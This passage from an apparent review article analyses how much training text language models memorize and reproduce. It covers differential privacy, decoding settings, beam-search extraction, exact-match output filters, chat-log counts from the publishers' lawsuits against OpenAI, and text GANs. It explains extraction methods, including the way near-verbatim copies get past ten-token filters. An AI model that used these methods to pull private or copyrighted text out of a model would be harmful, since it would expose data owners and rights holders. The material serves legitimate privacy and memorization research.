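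The guarantee depends on what counts as one piece of data. For VaultGemma it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. If a passage occurs in seven sequences, the standard calculation raises $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 14, and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. The guarantee is therefore weakest for repeated text, which models memorize most readily. A 100,000-token novel fills about 98 sequences even if it occurs only once, so the guarantee provides almost no formal protection for the novel as a whole.

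The developers found no memorization in the model trained with differential privacy. They prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its next 50 tokens with the original text, counting both exact matches and those within 10% by edit distance. If none of a million random passages matches, the true rate is very probably below about 3 in a million. They did detect memorization in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

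The price is a much weaker model, as the next table shows with scores in percent.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Differential privacy explains only part of the gap with Gemma 3, which also has a newer design and training recipe. The developers estimate that private training now produces models comparable to ordinary ones from about five years earlier. A weaker model would probably memorize less even without the noise, so the absence of detected memorization can't be attributed entirely to the privacy guarantee.

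Training with differential privacy reduces factual accuracy as well as memorization of wording. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles that were too new to be in its original training data. They then had it write articles and checked individual claims against the real Wikipedia articles. On AI topics, an automatic checker judged 37.7% of claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with $\varepsilon$ set to 16, and 31.6% with the stricter setting of $\varepsilon = 8$. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at $\varepsilon = 8$ it seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics. The drop at $\varepsilon = 16$ was not statistically significant on its own, though human raters also found more unsupported claims at that setting.

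Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more candidate tokens. A model that hasn't learned a fact often states a wrong one instead of leaving it out. A fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it, because private training limits how much the model can learn from any one sequence.

### Rates that developers report

Some developers test their own models and publish the results. The main tests differ in what they measure.

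| Models | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | About a million training passages, 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation; exact or within 10% edits | None detected |
| Other Gemma models | Similar samples and the same test, though some older models have no figure for near matches | Detectable in all, and generally lower in newer models |
| Apertus 8B and 70B | Public-domain books inserted up to 128 times, with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens; Rouge-L | About 0.18, the same as for unrelated books |

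Apertus is a family of open models trained with goldfish loss, and *Apertus* (2025) presents the result as successful prevention of memorization. The normally trained 8-billion-parameter model supports that interpretation, since it scored above 0.95 on a similar test. But the comparison is inexact because the models were trained on different amounts of data, and dilution in a larger dataset could by itself weaken the effect of 128 copies.

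A Rouge-L score can't be compared with the share of passages a model reproduces, because the score measures overlap for particular books, which the developers included a chosen number of times, while the share averages over a broad sample in which most passages may be rare. Even two shares can differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Google samples evenly across its collections, so a small collection full of repeated text can affect the average more than it would in a sample weighted by size. Shares also depend on what counts as a match. For Gemma 3, near matches were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones, so a developer who counted only exact matches would report a far lower rate for the same model.

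The amount of text in 50 tokens also varies. In the GPT-Neo training data, 50 tokens averaged 127 characters. Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens includes more long words and phrases, so its 50-token passages probably contain more text and are harder to reproduce. However, Xiong and colleagues cite evidence that larger vocabularies lead models to memorize more sequences, particularly names and web addresses that become single tokens.

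Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues add that the figure in such reports is a generation rate, not a memorization rate. It is the share of training passages that a model completes, with no control for how many similar unseen passages it would also complete. The team's Wikipedia test showed that when continuations are short, a sizeable share of the rate can come from passages the model could complete without having seen them. Such completions should be rarer when continuations are 50 tokens long, except perhaps in code or templated text.

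Some documents describe precautions instead of results. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) states that the developers filtered the pre-training data to reduce the risk of recitation. Filtering could help, but nobody can tell how much without measuring recitation before and after it.

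## How the prompt and the decoding method change the rate

The amount of training text a model reproduces depends partly on the prompt and on how the software picks each token. Two teams that test the same weights on the same passages can therefore report very different rates.

### Temperature

Suppose a model has memorized a 50-token passage. At every step it gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and a single rival 0.1. Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

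$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so the correct token's probability becomes 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988. At a temperature of 2, the power is one half, and the probability falls to 0.75. If the same probabilities applied to each token of a 50-token passage, the chance of reproducing the whole passage would be about 54% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 1 in 1.8 million at a temperature of 2.

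| Decoding method | Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole passage | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.988 | 54% | 4 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.9 | 0.5% | 580 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.75 | 0.00006% | 5.3 million |

A low temperature favors the model's first choice, so it helps only where that choice is correct. Suppose that at one of the 50 steps the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and another token 0.6. Greedy decoding then always fails, while sampling succeeds in 0.2% of attempts at a temperature of 1, 17% at 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.1. A moderately low temperature works best here because it makes the 49 easy tokens nearly certain and leaves a reasonable chance of picking the correct token at the difficult step.

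### Top-*k* sampling and repeated attempts

Top-*k* sampling also shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens. If the 40 most probable tokens hold 98% of the probability at every step, discarding the rest raises the correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.918 and the whole passage's from 0.5% to 1.4%. But if the correct token falls outside the top 40 at even one step, the passage's probability is zero.

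*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* reports that greedy decoding narrowly fails to extract a passage of *The Great Gatsby* from Llama 1 13B, but top-*k* sampling with *k* set to 40 extracts it about one time in seven. The Pythia passage described earlier shows a similar pattern.

The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of them exactly, while 1.42% had at least a 0.1% chance per attempt of exact reproduction under top-*k* sampling. Hayes and colleagues found a similar gap with Enron emails. In both studies, the higher figure includes passages that would take many attempts to reproduce. A passage with a 0.1% chance per attempt needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

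### Searching for near-copies

Sampling from a model may produce a memorized passage with a comma moved or a word respelled. To calculate how likely this is, we would have to add up the probabilities of every version close enough to the original, and there are too many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token passage differ from it in two tokens or fewer. We could instead sample repeatedly and count the near-copies, but if they come up once in a thousand attempts, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples for each passage.

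The same researchers published a cheaper method in March 2026, called decoding-constrained beam search. With their usual settings, it works as follows:

1. Give the model the prefix and find its 40 most probable next tokens, rescaling their probabilities as top-*k* sampling does. Keep the best 20 as the first tokens of 20 candidate continuations.
2. Extend every candidate with each of its own 40 most probable next tokens. This makes 800 longer candidates. Multiply each candidate's probability by the probability of its new token.
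3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and repeat step 2.
4. At the fiftieth token, keep all 800. Discard those more than five edits away from the original and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The total is a lower bound on the chance of getting a near-copy, because the search may have dropped some versions. For the *Gatsby* passage, the exact text has a probability of 14.3%, and the near-copies the search found, including the exact text, have a total probability of 71.6%.

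Twenty candidates are usually enough because a memorized passage consists mostly of the token the model ranks most likely at each step. Any other token has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten of them would bring the continuation's probability below 0.1%. A 50-token continuation above that threshold can therefore contain at most nine. The search can still miss a passage that begins with an unlikely token, or one whose probability is split among many slightly different versions.

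The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. In one test, it found 89% of the near-copy probability that the researchers estimated from 10,000 samples, while a typical batch of 20 samples contained no near-copy. A faster variant drops any candidate that can no longer finish within five edits, so it can stop early when the model has not memorized the passage. Both versions require token probabilities, so an outsider can't use either version on a chatbot that returns only text.

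The table shows the results for OLMo 2 32B on the Wikipedia passages.

| Test | Exact copies | Copies within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance under top-*k* sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest rate is four times the lowest, even though the weights and passages are the same. The rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the training cutoff, so the higher rates under the looser criterion are not simply due to predictable text.

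The gap was larger for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, where 1,606 passages reached the 0.1% threshold only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one correct token was outside the top 40. An exact test records no risk for one passage that the model had a 78% probability of producing with an extra space after a dash ("money— that" instead of "money—that"). The researchers suggest that Llama may have trained on several editions of the novel with different spelling and punctuation.

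### Longer prefixes

A longer prefix usually raises the rate. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested three assistants on about 49,000 passages of ordinary web text from the Pile. They gave each model 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 32. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was above about one in nine million, high enough that an attacker could extract the text with roughly six million attempts. The table gives the share of passages that were extractable.

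| Model | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.23% | 0.78% | 1.34% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 0.18% | 0.66% | 1.18% |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.09% | 0.58% | 1.16% |

A short prefix may fit thousands of documents, each with a different continuation. A longer prefix fits fewer, so the model can put more of its probability on the right continuation. Rates from studies with different prefix lengths are therefore not comparable.

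A longer prefix also makes unseen text easier to predict, so some of the increase probably isn't memorization. The study has no control group of unseen passages to show how much. In one of its examples, a forum post repeats itself, and the 64-token prefix contains nearly all the words the model has to produce. A model could copy them from the prompt without having seen the post in training.

### Text placed before the prefix

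Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Earlier research had suggested that this makes a model less likely to leak its training data, since it can rely on the documents instead. Satvaty and colleagues tested this by placing a document before each prefix, either the most similar or the least similar one in a collection of encyclopedia articles, medical abstracts, and web forum questions and answers.

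Most extractable passages remained extractable when a similar document was added, and passages well above or below the threshold almost never crossed it. With a 32-token prefix, 116 passages were extractable from Llama 3 without an added document and 95 with a similar one. The reported overlap implies that 88 passages were in both groups, so adding the document made 28 passages no longer extractable and 7 others newly extractable.

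They conclude that context suppresses extraction more often than it enables it. Their figures support this for the shortest prefixes, but not clearly for longer ones. With 128-token prefixes, the number of extractable passages rose from 659 to 672 for Llama and from 582 to 592 for OLMo, and fell from 571 to 567 for Falcon.

Text placed before a passage's opening can greatly change the chance that a model reproduces the passage. Given only the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama 3 had about a one in 1.7 billion chance of producing the next 32 tokens exactly. The chance rose to about one in 6,700 when the opening followed a retrieved text that included a forum discussion of words for someone who loves silence. A test that uses only the opening would miss this passage.

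The chat format has a much larger effect. Adding a chat template, which inserts a marker between the user's message and the model's reply, substantially lowered the measured rate for all three models at every prefix length. In the original document the suffix came directly after the prefix, so the marker interrupts the sequence the model learned in pre-training. The drop fits the earlier finding that ChatGPT completed very few of the passages that a related model without the chat format could complete.

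### Filters that block exact matches

A company can also check the model's output without changing the model. The software keeps an index of text that it must not repeat, such as every ten-token sequence in a collection of books. Before adding a token, it looks up that token together with the previous nine. If the index contains the sequence, the software uses another of the model's candidate tokens instead. The output can then never contain ten consecutive tokens from the protected text.

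This guarantee doesn't rule out near-verbatim copies. If every tenth token of a 50-token passage differs from the original, no run of matching tokens is longer than nine, so the passage gets through. It still counts as near-verbatim by the usual cutoff because it is only five edits away from the original.

Such changes can occur without the user planning them. When the filter rejects a token, the model's input still contains the passage up to that point, so the model can often return to the original text after one substitute token. This may be how Copilot produced the misspelled licence that got past its filter.

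A filter for shorter sequences would catch more near-copies, but it would also block common phrases such as "at the end of the". A filter that allows for small differences avoids some of this problem but has to compare the output with far more possible versions. Either kind can block text that people are entitled to, such as a software licence or a short quotation. A filter also doesn't change the weights, so anyone who can download the model can run it without one.

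### Copying in ordinary chats

Most chatbot users never give the chatbot the opening of a book and ask for the rest. To estimate how often they get copied text anyway, researchers need records of real conversations, which companies rarely share. The largest published counts come from the copyright lawsuits that news publishers and authors have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York.

Not all copied text in those records comes from the weights. Rijo points out in *Explaining regurgitation* (2026) that a chatbot that retrieves an article from the web can repeat it without having memorized it. The reader can't tell which source the text came from, but only text from the weights is evidence of memorization.

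Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that Microsoft searched 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot and found 24 responses that shared at least 30 words with one of the authors' books. An expert for the publishers found 59,545 conversations, or 0.7%, that shared at least 16 words with news content that Copilot had used to ground its answers. The 0.7% figure mostly concerns retrieval, so it isn't a memorization rate. It also doesn't represent typical conversations, because the 8.2 million were selected for mentioning the publishers' websites.

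The counts also need a human baseline, since people repeat each other's words too. The accidental overlaps that Nasr and colleagues found in news articles were up to 25 tokens long, or about 18 words. A 16-word match could therefore be a coincidence, but a 30-word match is unlikely to be, though it may be a quotation.

### The 24 copies in 20 million chats

The most often quoted count comes from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September. OpenAI reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies, a rate of 0.00012%. According to the company, experts for the New York Times and the Daily News group found a rate of 0.00011%, and experts for the other publishers found lower ones. The longest copies were 29 and 43 words. For the authors' books, OpenAI gives a rate of at most 0.00007%,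 with copies typically a few dozen words long.

Some of these rates are hard to compare because their denominators or criteria differ. One publisher's expert reported 0.000002%, which must have a different denominator because it would be less than one conversation in 20 million. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) quoted an earlier estimate by the publishers' expert that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, contained relevant information. That category is broader than verbatim copying.

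OpenAI's figure is also narrower than a general rate of copying, because its expert searched only for the works named in the news lawsuits. Copied song lyrics, software licences and other newspapers' articles would not count. An exact search can also miss copies with small changes. The publishers had asked for conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, so the sample does not test current models.

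The experts on both sides also wrote their own prompts, with very different results.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 million user conversations | 24 contained a verbatim copy of a publisher's article |
| OpenAI's prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | No copies in more than 68,000 outputs |
| OpenAI's adversarial prompts for 19 articles | An average of 2.3% of each article's content |
| More than 250 million prompts by the publishers' experts | Partial copies of under 2.6% of the articles tested; on average, under 4.4% of each |

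The last two percentages measure how much text a determined tester could obtain, not shares of conversations. OpenAI says the publishers' experts also used settings and models that weren't available to ordinary ChatGPT users.

The Times had shown in its original complaint that the right prompt can make a model reproduce much more of some articles. Its exhibit, *One Hundred Examples of GPT-4 Memorizing Content from The New York Times* (2023), lists articles for which GPT-4 returned long stretches of the remaining text when given the first part. These examples prove that GPT-4 could do this, but calculating a rate would also require the number of articles tried.

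### The publishers' objections

The publishers argue that the 20 million conversations are not a fair sample. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on them for any purpose. They make several allegations:

- OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them.
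- The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million only because OpenAI misrepresented how hard its records were to search. The company already had a searchable set of 78 million.
- OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. As a result, the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT retrieved articles from the web.

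OpenAI disputes that the larger set would have added anything, and has told the court that the set came from the same pool of conversations as the sample.

The complaint about retrieval could matter a great deal for the lawsuit, but it matters less for memorization, because retrieved text doesn't come from the weights. The replacements alone are also unlikely to hide a high rate of memorized copying. If the original 2 million conversations had contained copies at 100 times the rate found in the sample, the total would have been about 260 (0.0013%) instead of 24.

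The deleted conversations are a more serious problem because they include chats that users chose to delete or not to save, and nobody can now check whether those users were more likely to ask for copyrighted text. The publishers want the court to find that the full records would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying, but the missing records can't establish that either.

### Why a tiny chat rate and a memorized book can both be real

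A rate of 0.00012% seems to contradict the finding that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book. The models are different, but the figures would be compatible even if they came from the same one, because the denominators are different. The chat rate is a share of all conversations, whatever they are about. Coverage is a share of one book, given the right prefix at every point. For chats,

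$$\text{share with a copy} = \text{share that invite a memorized passage} \times \text{share of those in which the model produces it}$$

If one conversation in 100,000 contains a suitable prompt, and the model produces the passage in 12% of those, the overall rate is 0.00012%. A model could have memorized a thousand novels and still have a rate this low if people rarely asked for them. A coverage test supplies a suitable prompt every time, so its result doesn't depend on how often users write one.

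A model can memorize a lot of text and still rarely copy it in chats, so neither coverage nor the chat rate can replace the other as a measure. Even a low chat rate can mean many copies when a service is large. At 0.00012%, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim copies of the publishers' articles.

Matthew Sag, a law professor who supports neither side, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that a court should judge outputs under realistic conditions, which favors using the chat rate as the measure. The publishers' case against OpenAI now rests mainly on the copying done for training. They are pressing their claims about outputs only against Microsoft until the court decides the sanctions motion, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). As of November 11, Judge Sidney Stein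 had not taken up the central question of whether the training was fair use, Hendrix reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

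## Whether adversarial fine-tuning removes copying

Unlike decoding settings and output filters, further training changes a model's weights, so it might remove some of the text the model stored during next-token training. One candidate is adversarial training, in which a model learns to generate text that a second network can't distinguish from real text. Researchers began building such systems, called text GANs, in 2016, and usually trained the model on next-token prediction before training it adversarially.

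Lee and Ha (2023), in *Unsupervised Text Embedding Space Generation Using Generative Adversarial Networks for Text Synthesis*, argue that the first stage of training makes these models reproduce training sentences and that the second, adversarial stage doesn't undo this. The models are small and outdated, but Lee and Ha measured copying before and after adversarial training.

### How a text GAN works

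A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposing objectives. The generator produces samples. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated samples and outputs the probability that each one is real. The objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

where $D(x)$ is the discriminator's probability for sample $x$. Training the discriminator raises this quantity, and training the generator lowers it.

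GANs first succeeded with images. An image is a grid of numbers, so the discriminator's gradient can show how to adjust each pixel slightly to make the image more realistic, and training can update the generator's weights to match. This kind of adjustment doesn't work for text because tokens are discrete. If the generator picks "dog", there is no slightly different token to move to.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got around this by using the discriminator's output as a reward for reinforcement learning:

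1. The generator writes a sentence one token at a time.
2. At each token, the software completes the sentence several times from that point and averages the discriminator's scores for the results. This average is the token's reward. If three completions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reward is 0.6.
3. An update to the generator's weights makes tokens with high rewards more probable.
4. The discriminator trains on real sentences and newly generated ones, and the cycle repeats.

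The completions are necessary because the discriminator can score only whole sentences. *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey, gives the generator's loss on a sentence as

$$L = -\sum_{t} R_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $R_t$ is the reward for token $x_t$. This is the next-token loss with two changes: the text is the model's own output, and the reward determines how much each token counts. Adversarial training can therefore reinforce only sentences that the generator already produces. If one of these is a memorized training sentence, the discriminator has trained on that same sentence as a real example, so the copy will probably earn a high reward and become more probable. Nothing in the objective penalizes copying.

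There is also a reason to expect adversarial fine-tuning to reduce copying. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) points out that next-token training is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the reward is a sentence's probability in the data divided by its probability under the model. A sentence that isn't in the training data gets no reward. A discriminator, by contrast, can give a high score to a plausible new sentence. The effect on copying depends on how well the discriminator generalizes. If it has memorized the training set, only copies will get high rewards.

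### Why text GANs started with next-token prediction

A generator with random weights produces random tokens. The discriminator quickly learns to score all its sentences as fake, so almost every token gets the same low reward and the updates have no useful direction. Yu and colleagues therefore trained the generator by next-token prediction until it stopped improving, then began adversarial training. When they cut this first stage to 20 epochs (passes through the data), adversarial training improved the generator slowly and erratically.

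*On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) compared several text GANs on about 600,000 short English sentences. Without pre-training, most of the GANs that generated discrete tokens did barely better than random. The best results on the paper's main measure came from the lowest learning rate in the adversarial stage, which in effect skipped that stage. If the most successful text GANs stayed close to their pre-trained state, they probably kept much of what they had memorized.

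The usual measures of quality would not have revealed this. Semeniuta and colleagues note that a model would score perfectly on all of them if it stored the training set and output its sentences at random.

### Copying before and after adversarial training

Lee and Ha used DailyDialog, a collection of about 11,000 everyday English conversations that provided 87,000 training sentences, and limited sentences to 16 tokens. Their baseline was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, trained by next-token prediction. They compared it with models that received the same pre-training and then up to 20 epochs of adversarial or reward-based training.

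An output counted as a copy if it matched a training sentence exactly and was longer than two-thirds of the maximum length, which means at least 11 tokens. This rule excludes sentences like "I'm fine", which a model could produce by coincidence. They combined copying and variety in a data synthesis ratio:

$$\text{DSR} = \frac{2 \times R_{\text{syn}} \times R_{\text{unq}}}{R_{\text{syn}} + R_{\text{unq}}}$$

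$R_{\text{syn}}$ is the share of generated sentences that are not copies, and $R_{\text{unq}}$ is the number of different sentences divided by the total number generated. The ratio is the harmonic mean of these two values, so it is low if either one is low. A model that copies nothing but produces only 15 different sentences per 1,000 gets a ratio of 0.03, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.51.

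The table shows the results, with copying calculated as $1 - R_{\text{syn}}$.

| Model | Training after next-token prediction | Copied | Different sentences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | None | 7.5% | 98.7% | 0.955 |
| SeqGAN | Adversarial | 11.7% | 87.7% | 0.880 |
| RankGAN | Adversarial, with a discriminator that ranks sentences | 10.5% | 88.6% | 0.890 |
| MaliGAN | Adversarial, with an objective closer to maximum likelihood | 0% | 1.5% | 0.030 |
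| PG-BLEU | Reward for similarity to reference texts | 44.5% | 58.4% | 0.569 |
| GPT-2 | None | 0% | 4.0% | 0.078 |
| TESGAN | Adversarial training of a separate generator | 0% | 93.6% | 0.967 |

SeqGAN and RankGAN appear to support the claim, since both copied slightly more after adversarial training than the LSTM did without it. PG-BLEU's high rate is less surprising. Its reward, as Yu and colleagues describe it, is a BLEU score that uses the training data as the reference, so an exact copy of a training sentence earns the maximum. PG-BLEU's result is therefore evidence about this particular reward rather than about discriminators.

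The figures for SeqGAN and RankGAN come from the first epoch of adversarial training, when their overall results were best. Copying rose as training continued, though RankGAN's rate fell somewhat at the end.

| Epoch | SeqGAN: copied | SeqGAN: different sentences | RankGAN: copied | RankGAN: different sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 87.7% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| 5 | 36.1% | 56.8% | 14.9% | 79.1% |
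| 10 | 66.0% | 25.1% | 20.1% | 68.7% |
| 15 | 97.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 0.1% | 16.4% | 63.4% |

### Mode collapse

By epoch 15, SeqGAN was producing only 15 different sentences per 1,000. This is mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a small part of the variety in its training data. It is common because the discriminator scores each sentence separately, so the generator can keep earning a high reward by repeating a convincing sentence. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) found that the variety of a generator's output fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. They also reported that most official text GAN programs were prone to extreme collapse.

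Collapse makes the copying rate hard to interpret. If a generator outputs one memorized sentence 500 times, that appears to count as 500 copies. Once a generator produces only a few distinct sentences, the rate depends mainly on whether those are long sentences from the training set. Most of SeqGAN's output consisted of such sentences, and none of MaliGAN's did, but neither figure is a good measure of how much of the training set the model had memorized.

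Repetition could even explain the small increase in copying during SeqGAN's first epoch. For every 1,000 sentences, the LSTM produced 75 copies and 13 repeats, while SeqGAN produced 117 copies and 123 repeats. The 42 additional copies could all be among the 110 additional repeats, in which case SeqGAN reproduced no more of the training set than the LSTM. Counting how many different training sentences each model copied would show whether this is true.

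A fair comparison would also give both models the same amount of variety. Lowering the temperature makes a next-token model's output less varied too, and often increases copying. Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature to compare quality on a test from the original SeqGAN study. Another network had written the training data for this test, so they could score each model by how improbable its sentences were under that network, with lower scores being better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and a next-token model scored 9.40, but at a temperature of 0.4 the next-token model scored 5.50. Lowering the temperature therefore improved the score more than adversarial training did. It might also explain the increase in copying, since the LSTM might also copy 11.7% of its sentences at a temperature that made its output as repetitive as SeqGAN's.

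### Why TESGAN copied nothing

TESGAN is Lee and Ha's own system, and they attribute its low copying to a generator that never trains on text directly. The generator turns random noise into a grid of numbers, called a seed, with the same shape as the embeddings of a 16-token sentence. Embeddings are continuous, so gradients from the discriminators can reach the generator without a reward. A separate GPT-2 model then writes the text, taking the seed as if it were one line of a conversation and generating the next line.

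TESGAN generates all its text with a GPT-2 that was fine-tuned on the same dialogues by next-token prediction, then frozen before the adversarial stage. The absence of copies in its output therefore can't show that avoiding autoregressive training prevents copying.

The unusual prompt is a more likely explanation, because an artificial seed may not resemble any real line closely enough to trigger a memorized passage. In a control that supports this explanation, Lee and Ha fed random noise straight into the GPT-2. It also copied nothing, and 86.9% of its sentences were different, though much of the output was nonsense, such as "Left and go to go to go". Training the generator made the sentences more fluent, but the absence of copying didn't depend on it. The GPT-2 may still have memorized some of the dialogues, which prompting it with their real opening lines could reveal.

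The data synthesis ratio stayed high when GPT-2 was replaced with three smaller models trained from scratch, so GPT-2's earlier training on web pages is an unlikely explanation for the result. But the smaller models also learned to write by next-token prediction, so this test doesn't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of autoregressive training.

The GPT-2 also copied nothing when it generated sentences without a seed. Both it and the LSTM had trained on the dialogues by next-token prediction, so this result counts against a simple link between autoregressive training and copying. The GPT-2's lack of variety weakens the evidence, but perhaps not completely. Only 4.0% of its outputs were different sentences, so a batch of 1,000 would contain 40. If each had a 7.5% chance of being a copy, as the LSTM's outputs did, the chance of finding no copies would be only about 4%. For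 MaliGAN's 15 different sentences, that chance would be 31%, so the lack of copies in its output is very weak evidence.

Sentence length could also explain some of the zeros. Four of the five sample sentences from TESGAN in the main experiment, including "What happened?", have fewer than 11 tokens, so they would not count as copies even if they appeared word for word in the training data. A model that writes shorter sentences will therefore tend to have a lower copying rate, regardless of how much it has memorized. The exact-match rule also misses any copy with a single changed word.

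The LSTM's 7.5% copying rate, by contrast, may be too high. Some matches of 11 to 16 tokens could be coincidences, since everyday conversation is full of stock phrases, and the rate doesn't correct for this.

### A text GAN without pre-training

Removing next-token training altogether is a more direct test of the claim. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues did this with ScratchGAN, whose generator is an LSTM that writes one token at a time but learns only from a discriminator. They had the discriminator score the sentence after every token, so that even a poor generator received some useful feedback. They also used large batches to reduce random variation in the updates, and regularized the discriminator to keep it from memorizing the data. They trained the model from 50 different random starting points, and none of the runs collapsed.

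"Training Language GANs from Scratch" tests ScratchGAN, a model trained on about 300,000 sentences from news articles. For each generated sentence, the paper measures the longest sequence of words that also occurs in the training set. It does the same for sentences from a next-token LSTM and for real news sentences held out of training. ScratchGAN's output had fewer sentences with a match of five or more words than either of the other two sets.

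The real sentences are a useful control, but generated text may overlap with the training set less than real news does because it is worse English. A model that rarely writes five natural words in a row will produce few long matches, whether or not it has memorized anything. One ScratchGAN sentence begins "Paul have got a fine since the last 24 game". ScratchGAN's perplexity on unseen news was 154, compared with 42 for the next-token model. This comparison favors the next-token model, whose training directly lowers perplexity, but the gap is large.

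ScratchGAN shows that a generator can learn from a discriminator without copying long stretches of its training text, but a generator that writes as well as a next-token model might still copy them.

Other evidence suggests that next-token pre-training doesn't completely determine how much a model copies. In *SDA*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a pre-trained generator to imitate, alternately, real sentences and the best of its own output. They report that its output overlapped less with the training set than that of the pre-trained model alone or of one with ordinary adversarial training. But they measured overlap with BLEU, which can't show whether the model copied whole sentences.

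### What became of text GANs

Text GANs were meant to improve on next-token training. When Caccia and colleagues compared the two across a range of temperatures, next-token models had better quality at every level of variety. They were also easier to train and needed less compute. ScratchGAN roughly matched a next-token LSTM on some measures, which gave little reason to switch.

The idea has returned in distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher's outputs. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and smaller open models as students. For each prompt, a discriminator compares the student's response with the teacher's, and its score for the student's response is the reward. Two later papers, *SODA* (2026) and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026),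 build on this work, the second by making the discriminator's reward more stable.

The method still starts with next-token prediction, training the student for one epoch on the teacher's responses before the adversarial stage. When Chi and colleagues skipped this step for a student with 7 billion parameters, its average score on the main test fell from 50.8 to 49.7. Even this version had been through next-token pre-training, because the student was already a finished assistant.

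They also found that a student trained only by next-token prediction shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the adversarially trained student did. They measured this overlap on test prompts, and neither student had trained on the teacher's responses to those prompts. They interpret the overlap as memorization of the teacher's local wording, but the next-token student had picked up more of the teacher's habits of phrasing rather than reproducing responses in its training data.

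## Whether reward-based fine-tuning removes memorized text or hides it

Developers fine-tune today's assistants with rewards based on human preferences or correct answers, and the resulting models usually copy less training text than their base models. This fine-tuning may erase memorized text from the weights, or leave it there and make the model less likely to output it.

### Removal and suppression

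*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, from suppression, which only keeps certain content out of the output. The difference matters most when anyone can download the weights, because further training can undo suppression.

The surest way to remove a text is to train a new model without it, which researchers often call the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues point out that this is usually too expensive and doesn't guarantee anything about the output. The new model may still produce something similar from the remaining data, as one did from near-duplicates in the removal experiment by Liu's team.

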